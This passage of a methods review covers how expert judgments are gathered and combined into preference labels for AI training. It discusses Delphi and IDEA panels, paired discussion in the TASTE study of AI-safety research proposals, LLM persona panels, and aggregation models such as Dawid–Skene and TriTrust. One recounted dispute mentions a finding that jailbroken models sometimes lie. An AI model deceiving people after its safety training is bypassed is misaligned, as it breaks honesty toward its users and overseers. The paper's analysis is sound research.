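Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* describes an early experiment in which they asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first anonymous answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After several more questionnaires, they ranged from 167 to 360. The answers had converged, but nobody ever learned the right number,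 so we can't tell from the experiment whether the later answers were better.

Dalkey and Helmer (1963) wrote that the Delphi method aims to obtain the most reliable consensus from a group of experts. Dalkey (1968) listed its three features in *Experiments in Group Prediction*. Nobody learns who gave which answer. The organisers feed each round's answers back to the group, usually as a statistical summary. The group's final answer is also a statistic, such as the median, so no chairperson decides what the group thinks.

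*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version of Delphi with four questionnaires, in which the organisers invite experts whose answers fall outside the middle half of the group's to defend or change them. Suppose seven experts give the probability that proposal A is better than proposal B as 30%, 55%, 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 90%. The middle half runs from 55% to 75%, so the organisers would invite the experts who said 30% and 90%. If the expert at 30% knows that someone has already tried A and failed, the whole group can learn from the defence. But if that expert has little time, they can also move to 55% and avoid writing anything.

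Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, used the method for comparisons, so their study is closer to preference labelling. Five professional software engineers ranked eight short pieces of Java code by how hard they were to understand. A ranking of eight items gives 28 pairwise preference labels.

In the first round, each engineer worked alone, described what each of the eight pieces of code did, ranked them and gave reasons. In the second, the engineers saw the other rankings without names, with a list of specific disagreements and the arguments on each side, and ranked the code again. The third round was an anonymous web forum. A moderator organised the disputed points and prompted the engineers to reply, but did not comment on their judgments. Arvan and colleagues planned to stop once all five rankings were identical. They set a limit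 of three rounds because further rounds usually change little.

| Round | New information for the engineers | Disputed pairs out of 28 | Kendall's W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 13 | 0.74 |
| 2 | Anonymous rankings and reasons | 10 | 0.85 |
| 3 | Anonymous discussion | 4 | 0.93 |

A pair is disputed if at least two engineers ordered it in opposite ways. Kendall's W is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. (The final rankings printed in the paper actually contain five disputed pairs.) By the end, two engineers would have given the same preference label on about 92% of pairs, ignoring ties. The number of disputed pairs fell more during the discussion than after the written summary, but with one panel of five people this could easily be chance.

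Arvan and colleagues define how hard code is to understand by what experienced engineers agree on, so they count convergence as success. A developer who wants to know which research proposal is better cannot define the answer as whatever experts agree on. The engineers also saw each other's opinions, and people who do so tend to converge whether or not they learn anything. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), a review that RAND published of its own method, concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

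Pressing for agreement can also hide differences. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, warn that experts may settle on a bland statement that everyone can accept and drop the conditions under which it holds. They also cite reports of studies in which more than 90% of the panel dropped out. If mostly dissenters leave, agreement rises even though nobody has changed their mind.

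### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) keeps the private estimates and the feedback between rounds but adds an open discussion. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, sets out the steps.

The experts first study the question and clarify what it means. Each then privately gives a lowest plausible probability, a highest plausible probability and a best guess, in that order. Starting with the extremes makes people think about evidence on both sides before they commit to a number. The organisers hold back background material until after this first estimate, because experts tend to anchor on figures they see.

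Next, the experts see how their estimates compare with everyone else's. A facilitator then leads a discussion to bring out different readings of the question and get the experts to examine each other's evidence. The experts do not have to agree. Afterwards, each gives a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically, in the simplest case by averaging them.

Suppose five experts estimate the probability that proposal A is better than proposal B, and their first estimates are 75%, 70%, 65%, 40% and 35%. During the discussion, the expert at 40% realises she had overlooked A's control condition and moves to 65%. The expert at 35% understands the experiment but thinks its question matters less than B's, so he stays at 35%. The average rises from 57% to 62%. If the group had been told to reach a consensus, it would probably have recorded an unqualified preference for A,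 and the developer would not have known that one expert still favoured B for a reason nobody had refuted.

This example also goes beyond the protocol's intended use, because Hemming and colleagues restrict it to questions of fact and exclude value judgments. "Which proposal is better?" involves both, which is another reason to ask separately whether the experiment will work and whether it matters.

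### Errors that discussion removes and adds

Discussion can correct a mistake when someone in the group can recognise it. An expert who has misread a method section can reread it, and one who does not know that an experiment has already been done can learn of it from a colleague. Discussion can also reveal that two people disagreed only because they understood the question differently.

Discussion can make a group less accurate by making people defer to each other. Suppose five experts each pick the better of two AI outputs 70% of the time and err independently. Any two of them agree 58% of the time, and the majority is right 84% of the time. If a senior colleague who is right 75% of the time joins the discussion and all five adopt that person's view, agreement rises to 100% but the accuracy of the label falls to 75%, so an organiser who looked only at agreement would wrongly conclude that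 the discussion had helped.

A second private estimate protects against some of this, because an expert who kept quiet to avoid an argument can still write down what they think. It doesn't help when the experts have been persuaded of something false. If a confident panel member wrongly says that a proposal repeats published work, the other four may believe it and mark the proposal down in private too. Splitting the panel into separate groups limits the damage, because the mistake can then spread only within one group.

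In adjudication, which is common in the labelling of medical images, graders who disagree about an image discuss it until they settle on one label. This makes sense when one grader has overlooked something, such as a small lesion, because the other can point to it. With research proposals there is often nothing to point to, and a grader may give way because they are tired rather than persuaded. The final label also doesn't show that the graders disagreed.

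Most of the evidence that discussion improves accuracy comes from questions whose answers became known. Hemming and colleagues cite a geopolitical forecasting tournament in which adding discussion to a standard Delphi process made answers more accurate. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, report the same for estimates in natural resource management. Pooled estimates almost always beat those of individual experts, and the discussion round removed ambiguities and improved the estimates further.

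Predicting whether a published finding will replicate is closer to judging research. Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, had five groups of five people use the IDEA protocol on 25 findings that other teams had already tried to replicate. The pooled estimates were on the right side of 50% for 21 of the 25 findings (84%). Earlier surveys and prediction markets had been right 61% to 86% of the time on other sets of findings.

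Fraser and colleagues advise caution because most of the participants were psychologists judging psychology papers, and some may already have known how the replications turned out. With only 25 findings, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 64% to 95%. The result also reflects both the discussion and the averaging of 25 people's estimates, so it does not show how much the discussion contributed. The project later used its data to compare many formulas for combining the estimates, including some that give more weight to experts who seem better informed.

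### Paired discussion of research proposals

TASTE provides the most direct test of how discussion affects preference labels. Baig and colleagues used 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions about AI safety, and had four of their ten researchers judge each set of three. Working alone, each researcher scored the three proposals and gave one confidence rating for the set. Their instructions were to expect many near-ties and not to force a preference.

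The four researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs, and each revised their own scores without having to agree with their partner. Unlike members of a Delphi panel, they talked directly and knew whose opinion they were hearing.

Two people who have just talked will agree more, so Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not heard the conversation. If one partner talked the other into a mistake, agreement with the other pair would normally fall. The table shows the rate of this agreement, with the number of preferences in brackets.

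| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (109) | 46% (91) |
| Medium | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
| Strong | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
| All | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |

Baig and colleagues emphasise that agreement rose from 53% for all judgments before discussion to 68% for strong-confidence judgments after it. But this comparison also leaves out the less confident judgments. Agreement among strong-confidence judgments was already 59% before discussion, so six of the fifteen points do not depend on discussion.

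The other nine points could easily be due to chance. If each preference were an independent yes-or-no result, the difference between 59% and 68% would have a standard error of about 8.5 points, and a difference at least this large would occur by chance roughly a quarter of the time. This calculation is rough because some of the results average over two researchers from the other pair, which reduces the noise, while many preferences concern the same three proposals and partners who have just agreed with each other count twice, both of which increase it.

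Across all judgments, agreement fell from 53% to 49%, so the discussions would not have improved agreement for a developer who kept every label. Discussion may have mainly improved the confidence ratings. Researchers who heard a good counterargument may have become less sure, so that those who still felt strongly had better reasons. This would explain why agreement rose for strong-confidence judgments and fell for the rest. However, agreement on medium-confidence judgments was 42% after discussion, which is below chance and hard to explain except as noise, so the pattern may not mean much.

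Baig and colleagues also checked whether averaging could replace discussion. They took the judgments that researchers had made with strong confidence before discussion, and averaged each researcher's scores with their partner's earlier scores. Agreement with the other pair was 57%, compared with 68% after discussion. They conclude that discussion adds information missing from the separate scores. This is plausible, but only 44 preferences were left after averaging, and the 11-point difference has a standard error of almost 10 points.

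One researcher supplied 30 of the 58 strong-confidence preferences after discussion. That researcher agreed with the other pair 62% of the time, compared with 59% for all of their judgments before discussion. Six other researchers supplied the remaining 28 preferences and agreed with the other pair 75% of the time. Baig and colleagues point out that agreement rose for all seven, but the later figure for four of them is based on two to four preferences.

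The confidence filter seems to select easier pairs of proposals as well as better judgments. If researchers' errors were independent, 53% agreement would mean that each judgment was right about 62% of the time. Even someone who was always right would agree with the others on only 62% of the proposal pairs. The observed agreement of 68% is higher, so unless this is luck or the two pairs of researchers made the same mistakes, the other pair of researchers must also have judged these proposals more accurately than usual.

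Baig and colleagues selected even clearer cases by also requiring the researcher's two scores to differ by at least two points. Agreement then reached 83%, but on just 18 preferences, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 96%. The researchers had made about 540 comparisons between proposals written for the same question, and only 19 passed both filters.

To get a larger benchmark, Baig and colleagues added pairs of proposals written for different questions, which make up 74 of the final 92. Often nobody in another pair of researchers had scored both proposals, so they drew a score for each from researchers who had not discussed it with the person who supplied the label. This method gave their 77% estimate of human agreement. On the 50 pairs of proposals where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. The estimate also depends on which pairs they kept. They had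 to remove some because a few proposals appeared in too many pairs, and when they simulated removing pairs at random, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%.

In a second round of data collection, four of the ten researchers judged proposals for another 24 questions, which a language model had written from published papers. Agreement was much lower, and Baig and colleagues left these labels out of the benchmark because they considered them worse. The proposals may well have been harder to judge, but a developer who copies the procedure should be prepared for agreement this low.

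None of these percentages measures accuracy. If errors were independent, 68% agreement would imply that each researcher was right 80% of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, the same agreement would be consistent with guessing. Testing against a separate pair can reveal mistakes that spread in conversation, but not those that all four researchers brought from their field.

### Which disputes a discussion can settle

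The 129 disagreements that Baig and colleagues sorted by cause differ in how far a conversation could settle them.

| Main cause | Share | What discussion can do |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% | Share the evidence, but not supply the result |
| Different weight on importance, tractability or novelty | 21% | Show where the researchers differ |
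| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Correct the mistake |
| One researcher did not know of earlier work | 9% | Supply the missing fact |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Agree on a reading |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% | Little, unless organisers clarify the rule |
| Other | 19% | Depends on the case |

Misreading and missing knowledge account for 26% of the disputes, and a conversation should settle these most reliably. Before discussion, researchers disagreed with the other pair on 47% of preferences. If 26% of those disagreements had turned into agreements, the agreement rate would have risen from 53% to about 65%. Even if the researchers had then found another reason to disagree in half of those cases, it would have reached 59%. Instead, it fell to 49%. Either the conversations fixed fewer mistakes than we would expect from the list of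 causes, or they introduced new differences between the two pairs.

One of the recorded disputes shows why talking may not help. It concerned research on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. One researcher preferred a proposal to check whether jailbreaks leave detectable side effects, because it was a simple first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred the other proposal, citing a finding that jailbroken models sometimes lie. After they talked, she scored the two equally but still ranked her favourite slightly ahead, and he kept his original order. Each now understood the other's reasons, but they weighted novelty differently, and no further fact about jailbreaks would have changed that.

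Discussion can resolve only some disputes over expected results. A researcher who thinks a technique will generalise can describe earlier experiments, and a sceptical partner may reasonably become less sceptical. If both have read the same papers and still disagree, only running the experiment will settle it, and more rounds would mostly measure who is more willing to give way. Organisers can prevent some of the remaining disputes with less effort by rewriting confusing proposals and clarifying the instructions before anyone starts.

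Discussion is best at exposing errors that only one person has made. If both partners misread a sentence in the same way, they don't disagree, so the mistake isn't among the 129 disputes.

### Checking one's own ratings

An expert working alone may be able to correct a misreading. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) offers a small test of this. It contains 951 critiques of arguments about topics such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central its target is to the argument, how strongly it attacks that target and how clear it is. Like research proposals, these critiques have no accessible answer key.

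In a test by Cooper and colleagues, four people rated 52 critiques without seeing each other's ratings, and two others rated some of them. The group then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings and some time discussing in writing. They were told to change a rating only because of an argument, not because others disagreed. Cooper and colleagues used the group's final average as the best available answer and measured each rater's distance from it, with 0 meaning identical ratings.

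| Ratings | Distance from the final average |
|---|---|
| First ratings, all raters | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Emery Cooper's first ratings | 0.123 |
| Emery Cooper's ratings after checking them herself | 0.077 |
| Final ratings, all raters | 0.058 to 0.069 |

Emery Cooper, who rated almost the whole dataset, reviewed most of her ratings before any discussion. This reduced their distance from the final average by 37%. Her first ratings were among the farthest in the group from that average, but her revised ratings were slightly closer to it than anyone else's first ratings. Reviewing her ratings alone took her at least 70% of the way from her initial distance to the distance that raters reached after the meetings.

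This was one person, and several things could exaggerate the benefit. She had made many of her first ratings under earlier versions of the instructions, so some of her corrections may only reflect the changed instructions. While checking, she could also see ratings from language models, though she felt they added little to rereading. Her final ratings were also part of the average she was measured against, so any opinion she kept throughout pulled that average towards her ratings.

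Still, rereading is simple enough that a developer should try it before organising meetings. It may also explain some of the corrections people make during discussions. All of the researchers in TASTE discussed their proposals, so those who corrected a misreading may have done so mainly because they looked again, rather than because they had a partner. A control group that reread the proposals alone would show how much discussion adds.

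The meetings resolved most of the large disagreements that remained in Cooper and colleagues' study. These disagreements most often came from different interpretations of a text or different views on how much detail a critique needs. Many large differences on correctness arose because someone had misjudged at a glance what share of the claims were true, and these were easy to fix. For almost all critiques with large disagreements, the final ratings were within 0.3 of each other.

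Three disagreements remained large. In one, the raters still found each other's reading of the text implausible. Another depended on whether a thought experiment felt convincing, and the third on whether the original argument already accounted for the critic's point. Occasionally the raters could find no concrete reason for a smaller difference in the middle of the scale, and discussing those cases further would probably not have helped.

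The raters sometimes agreed on how strong a critique was even when they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true. Asking about a single quality seems to have let them agree on that quality without settling the whole question, and the same might work for proposals. But most of these raters had built the dataset together, and Cooper and colleagues measured agreement among people who had talked to each other. TASTE's comparison with a separate pair is a much harder test, and hired experts who do not know each other would probably agree less.

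### Panels of language models

Language models can complete Delphi rounds in minutes. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) give one model five personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona makes an estimate and explains it. Another copy of the model summarises the estimates and arguments without attribution, and the personas then revise their estimates.

They first tested such panels on published results from three benchmarks of AI agents on computer security tasks. They hid one result at a time and asked a panel to estimate it from the others. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true success rates, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The estimates were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other results.

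These figures don't measure the effect of Delphi rounds, because Lorenz and Fritz averaged five separate answers from a single round, with no feedback or revision. The panels also relied on the names of the agents and benchmarks. Without them, the correlation within each type of task fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two. The personas were less reliable about their own uncertainty, since their plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time.

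Lorenz and Fritz used two rounds when they compared their model panels with human experts. In one study, two human panels had estimated the chance that criminals with access to an AI model would succeed in developing malware. GPT-5.1's panel differed from one human panel by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human panels differed from each other by almost 17. The model panels matched human experts less closely on sea levels. Both gave median estimates of about 65 millimetres for how much melting ice sheets would add to sea level by 2050 under strong warming, while the human median was 120.

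A question about ransomware shows how a mistake can survive the rounds. The panels had to estimate the size of a ransom payment, and the briefing included both the share of victims who pay and the average amount among those who do. In each panel, four of the five personas started by multiplying the two, which gave the average over all victims and put their estimates far below the human experts'. Group feedback could hardly correct a misreading that most of the group shared. Lorenz and Fritz found the problem by reading the explanations, and the estimates moved much closer to the human ones after they reworded the question.

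The rounds brought personas on the same model closer together but did little to close the gap between models. In the ransomware study, personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points before feedback and 0.5 after. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 after. Five personas on one model are therefore much closer to one judge answering five times than to a panel of five. Lorenz and Fritz suggest using disagreement in the first round, and between different models, as a better sign of uncertainty.

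All of these tasks required a number, and none involved choosing the better of two proposals, treatment plans or designs. The main test also provided many similar results to reason from. A panel of personas could estimate an agent's success rate very well and still share a single model's taste in research, and rounds of feedback would then reinforce that taste. In TASTE, the best single model matched researchers' labels much less often than other researchers did. Baig and colleagues did not test models in discussion.

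Speed and Metwally tested something slightly closer to expert preferences. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the questions behind six published statements of expert consensus, on topics such as insomnia and back pain, and its answers matched 95% of the conclusions. They told the model to use only evidence available at the time of each study, but its training data may have included the published conclusions, and an instruction cannot remove what a model has learned. The model's answers also matched the direction of a new panel's answers on 19 of 20 questions about insomnia. Experts had already agreed on the published conclusions, but a developer most needs help with pairs of outputs on which experts cannot agree.

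## Estimating expert reliability without known answers

Many research proposals will have no seed comparisons, so organisers must estimate reliability from the experts' answers alone. They can look for signs of good judgment in how an expert answers, or infer reliability from how often experts agree with each other or with their own earlier labels.

### Signs of good judgment

Hanea and colleagues tested whether experts' behaviour could replace seed questions. Participants in their replication study followed the IDEA protocol, so the researchers already had each person's lower and upper bounds, written reasons and revisions after discussion. Participants could also take a quiz on statistics and research methods beforehand. Each of these could be used to weight that person's judgments. Narrow bounds may mean that someone knows more about the finding, many distinct reasons may mean they have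 thought harder about it, and a large revision may mean they are open to evidence.

The researchers compared 21 ways of combining the estimates. They could use all 21 only on the replication data, because two older sets of geopolitical forecasts contained less information about the forecasters.

| Dataset | People | Questions | Extra information | Average Brier scores of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
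| Replications of published findings | 25 | 25 | Bounds, revisions, reasons, quiz, self-rated understanding | 0.11 to 0.15 |
| Geopolitical events, IDEA groups | 150 | 155 | Bounds, revisions | 0.09 to 0.10 |
| Geopolitical events, Good Judgment Project | 4,844 | 304 | None | 0.06 to 0.08 |

Within each dataset the rules scored almost the same, and Hanea and colleagues say the differences are too small to justify a strong ranking. The rule that most consistently did best takes the unweighted average of the experts' judgments and moves it away from 50%, on the theory that averages of good forecasts are too cautious. With the setting used for the replication data, an average of 60% becomes 77% and an average of 70% becomes 94%. The researchers chose the rule's settings using the known outcomes, which gave it an advantage. Because the rule leaves 50% unchanged, it can change the confidence attached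 to a preference label but not which output is preferred.

The plain average and the median were among the worst rules on several measures. Even so, the plain average was on the right side of 50% for more than 84% of the questions in each dataset, so there was little room for improvement.

Among the weighted rules, those based on the width of the bounds looked most promising. They made up four of the five rules with the best Brier scores on the replication data. Weighting by willingness to revise was the best rule at separating findings that replicated from those that didn't, but among the worst on the other measures and on the IDEA forecasts. Weighting by reasons produced poor Brier scores, perhaps because participants met in person and did not write down everything they said. Quiz scores correlated only weakly with accuracy.

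Hanea and colleagues doubt that these results justify extra work for the experts, such as a quiz. Using bounds adds less work, since the IDEA protocol already collects them. But experts who learn that narrow bounds earn more influence have a reason to narrow them, and confidence is a good guide to accuracy only in fields where people's beliefs are usually right.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Another approach estimates reliability from who agrees with whom, rather than from behaviour. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often each clinician makes mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the true answers. The method guesses the true labels, uses the guesses to estimate each judge's error rates, uses the error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats the last two steps until the estimates converge. Statisticians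 still apply it to medical experts. For example, *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* uses it for anaesthetists rating patients' health and dentists assessing teeth.

The full model gives each judge separate error rates for each true answer. This matters for a dentist who rarely misses decay but often reports it in healthy teeth. When experts pick the better of two outputs shown in random order, "first output better" and "second output better" differ only in the order of the outputs, so one accuracy per expert is enough.

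Suppose three experts judge five comparisons. The first guess gives each output a probability equal to its share of the votes.

| Comparison | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | First guess | After one iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A, 100% | A, 96% |
| 2 | A | A | B | A, 67% | A, 85% |
| 3 | B | B | A | B, 67% | B, 85% |
| 4 | A | B | A | A, 67% | A, 74% |
| 5 | B | B | B | B, 100% | B, 96% |

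An expert's estimated accuracy is the average probability of the labels they gave. For Expert 1 this is (1 + 0.67 + 0.67 + 0.67 + 1) / 5, or 80%. Expert 2 gets 73% and Expert 3 gets 67%.

The next step treats these accuracies as known and combines the votes using the weighted vote described earlier. Expert 1's vote multiplies the odds by 4, Expert 2's by 2.75 and Expert 3's by 2. In comparison 2, the first two experts chose A and the third chose B, so the odds for A are 4 × 2.75 / 2 = 5.5, or 85%. In comparison 4, Expert 2 disagreed with the other two, so the odds for their choice are 4 × 2 / 2.75 = 2.9, or 74%. Both splits counted equally in the first guess.

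A second iteration puts the experts' accuracies at 87%, 77% and 59%. With more iterations, these estimates approach 100%, 80% and 60%, and every label matches Expert 1's answer. The only evidence that Expert 1 is perfect is that the other two never outvoted them in five comparisons, which could easily happen by luck.

### How many shared comparisons it needs

One agreement rate cannot reveal two experts' separate accuracies, but three experts have three agreement rates, and this is just enough if their errors are independent. Writing a₁₂ for the agreement rate between experts 1 and 2, and so on, the earlier formula for two unequal judges gives

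(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

If Experts 1 and 2 agree on 74% of comparisons, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, then Expert 1's accuracy is 90%, Expert 2's is 80%, and Expert 3's is 70%. Calculating these accuracies doesn't require anyone to check the answers.

But small chance variations in the agreement rates can change the estimate a lot. With 100 comparisons judged by all three experts, each agreement rate has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points. If chance lowered the last rate from 62% to 57%, the formula would put Expert 1's accuracy above 100%, and if chance raised it to 67%, the formula would give 84%. Experts in different specialties may share far fewer than 100 comparisons, and McAndrew and colleagues list missing predictions among the major unsolved problems in combining expert opinion.

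Dawid–Skene does well when it has plenty of labels. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated five expert and seven mediocre annotators who labelled 1,500 items, with three labels per item. Dawid–Skene recovered the true label for 88.7% of the items, compared with 85.4% for majority vote. If the work was evenly divided, each annotator gave about 375 labels, far more than most specialists will supply.

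Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, compared Dawid–Skene with a plain average as the number of labels fell, using five language models as judges and human ratings as the standard. On 1,600 news summaries, Dawid–Skene scores had a rank correlation of 0.555 with the human ratings, compared with 0.521 for the plain average. On samples of 50 summaries, the correlations were 0.529 and 0.526. Ahn then repeated the comparison with 30 random panels of five models. With 50 items, Dawid–Skene did worse than the plain average on all three benchmarks (for example, 0.703 against 0.715 on dialogue responses).

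Preference labels should suffer less from this problem. The summaries had scores from 1 to 5, so Dawid–Skene had to estimate a table of 25 error rates for each judge, and with 50 items most cells had fewer than five observations. For a choice between two outputs, it has to estimate only one or two numbers per judge.

Ahn's study also suggests a check that organisers can make before using any such method. They calculate each judge's average agreement with the rest of the panel and see how much these averages differ. Across 60 panels, the gain from Ahn's own weighting method tended to be larger when the averages differed more (correlations of 0.73 and 0.61 on two benchmarks). If the averages are similar, organisers can count votes instead.

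### Shared mistakes and lone specialists

Dawid–Skene gives higher accuracy estimates to experts who agree with others, but agreement is a sign of accuracy only when experts err independently. Suppose two experts from the same laboratory always give the same label and are right 70% of the time, while a third expert, working independently, is right 80% of the time. The third agrees with each of the others on 62% of comparisons. The formula for three experts then estimates an accuracy of 100% for the two colleagues and 62% for the third expert, who is actually the most accurate.

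A specialist can lose influence by knowing something the other experts don't. Suppose four generalists and one specialist judge 100 comparisons. In 30 of them, the better output depends on a detail that only the specialist knows, and the generalists all choose the wrong one. On the other 70, each of the five is independently right 90% of the time. Overall, the specialist is right on 93% of comparisons and each generalist on 63%. Because the majority is wrong on the 30 difficult comparisons, Dawid–Skene would instead estimate about 93% for the generalists and about 63% for the specialist. More comparisons of the same kind would make these estimates more precise without correcting them.

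The method also assumes that every item has one true label. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied it to two sets of safety ratings by real people, who often disagreed. The method assigned more than 99% confidence to its label for 92% of the items in one set and 98% in the other, and counted legitimate disagreement from the minority as incompetence.

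Multiplying many votes together produces near-certainty even when the judges disagree. If 100 judges who are each right 60% of the time split 60 to 40, the odds for the majority's answer are 1.5²⁰, or more than 3,000 to 1. A developer who used that number as a soft label would erase the disagreement that soft labels are meant to preserve. When preferences depend partly on how much someone values novelty, a researcher with unusual priorities would get a low weight without having made a mistake.

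### Asking experts to predict the vote

The "surprisingly popular" rule is meant to let a specialist who is right prevail even when most of the panel disagrees. Each expert chooses an output and also predicts what share of the panel will choose each one. The rule selects the output that gets a larger share of the votes than the panel predicted on average.

*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) illustrates the idea with an example that also applies to two AI outputs, A and B. Suppose experts know that if A were better, 90% of them would choose it, and that if B were better, 60% would still choose A because it looks more impressive. In the actual vote, 60% choose A. Experts who choose A predict that 90% will do so, while those who choose B expect A's looks to mislead others and predict 60%. The average prediction is therefore 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%, or 78%. A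 gets fewer votes than predicted, so B is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct.

The rule can work in a panel of five. Suppose four generalists choose A and predict that 95% of the panel will agree, while the specialist chooses B and correctly predicts that 80% will choose A. The average prediction for A is 92%, but only 80% chose it, so the rule selects B.

One careless expert can produce almost the same pattern. Suppose A is better and each of five experts has a 95% chance of seeing this. Those who choose A predict that it will get 95% of the votes, and those who choose B predict that A will get 60%. In a large crowd of such experts, A gets 95% of the votes against an average prediction of about 93%, so the rule correctly picks A. In the panel of five, a single dissenter lowers A's share to 80% while the average prediction is 88%, so the rule picks B. At least one expert will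 dissent in 23% of such comparisons, and the rule will be wrong whenever that happens, whereas a simple majority would be wrong in only about 0.1% of comparisons.

Estimating a probability for each answer, instead of only picking one, may reduce the harm. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) did this using the same kind of predictions. Across 490 questions, the model's choices closely matched the surprisingly popular answers (kappa 0.9), but it had better Brier scores because its probabilities could reflect uncertainty. Organisers of a small panel could also use the predictions to identify dissenters who expected to be outvoted, and ask them to explain their answers before the label is settled, since they may know something the others don't.

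### Learning trust and preferences together

Some newer methods estimate each expert's reliability while they learn which outputs are better. They add one number per expert to the Bradley–Terry formula for preferences:

P(expert prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t(r_A − r_B)))

When the trust value t is 1, this is the ordinary formula. At t = 0 the expert is guessing, and at t = −1 they tend to choose the output with the lower score, so their labels are useful once reversed. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fit this formula to a fixed set of items by alternating between estimating scores and estimating reliabilities, much as Dawid–Skene does.

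*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a reward model, which can also score outputs that nobody has compared. The paper's method, TriTrust, learns whether to trust, ignore or invert each expert's judgments. The experts don't need to judge the same pairs, because all their labels train the same reward model.

Reversing the sign of every score difference and every trust value leaves all the formula's probabilities unchanged, so the labels alone cannot establish whether most experts are right or most are reliably wrong. TriTrust resolves this ambiguity by starting with equal trust and equal scores, so the first training step works roughly like a vote. In simulations, it learned the correct signs in all 200 runs with three reliable experts and one who tended to choose the worse option, but learned the wrong signs in all 200 runs with one reliable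 expert and three who tended to choose the worse option.

In a simulated robot task with three reliable experts and one whose labels were reversed, a robot trained with TriTrust succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with about half that for the best rival method using the same labels. However, the experts in all of these experiments were computer programs, and the tasks involved controlling simulated bodies, not judging text. Human experts rarely choose the worse output on purpose and are more likely to share a mistaken belief. If most of the panel shares one, TriTrust could learn to reverse the labels of the specialist who doesn't.

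Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, train a language model to choose from a fixed list of K answers, and treat each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

P(label) = β × P_model(label) + (1 − β) / K

Training adjusts the model and each annotator's β together. An annotator with β near 0 has almost no influence. Unlike Dawid–Skene, the method works with a single label per question, because it compares annotators with the model instead of with each other.

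REALM ranked simulated annotators in the correct order of expertise for all three small panels on each of five question sets. In panels of five and ten, the correlation between true and learned rankings ranged from 0.82 to 1.00. Its estimates of each annotator's expertise, β, were less reliable, especially on PIQA, a test of everyday physics with two options per question. For an annotator who was right 90% of the time, β should have been 0.80, but REALM learned 0.28, which corresponds to being right 64% of the time. Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that predictions are hardest to tell from random guesses when there are only two options, as there usually are for preference labels.

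*Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing* (2019) illustrates why experts are easier to identify when questions have more options. In its example, three experts and three random guessers answer questions with options from A to E. Two guessers will agree on only a fifth of such questions, compared with half when there are two options, so experts who keep agreeing stand out more.

REALM's largest improvement was also on PIQA. The largest model Ghiasvand and colleagues tested answered 76% of questions correctly with REALM and 26% with ordinary training. The paper describes the other two annotators as near-random, but they were right only 10% of the time. Since each question has two options, they were reliably wrong, and 63% of all the labels were wrong. REALM could have fitted those labels better by learning the opposite answers and treating the two bad annotators as reliable. It presumably gave more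 weight to the good annotator because the language model had already learned some everyday physics. A model being trained to judge research proposals may not have learned enough beforehand for REALM to identify the best expert in this way.

Ghiasvand and colleagues also tested REALM on three datasets with labels from real crowd workers. It was the best method in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 2.9 percentage points. In one comparison, on whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks, a model trained on all the workers' labels reached 93.5% accuracy with REALM, 91.6% with Dawid–Skene and 84.9% with majority vote. So weak identification on two-choice tasks doesn't necessarily prevent a method from improving accuracy.

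The researchers built these crowds from the workers who agreed most and least with the known answers, so differences in reliability were unusually large. On a fourth dataset, with trained raters of similar quality, REALM's advantage was between −0.2 and 0.4 points. A carefully recruited expert panel is probably more like those trained raters than like the selected crowds.

### Testing experts against themselves

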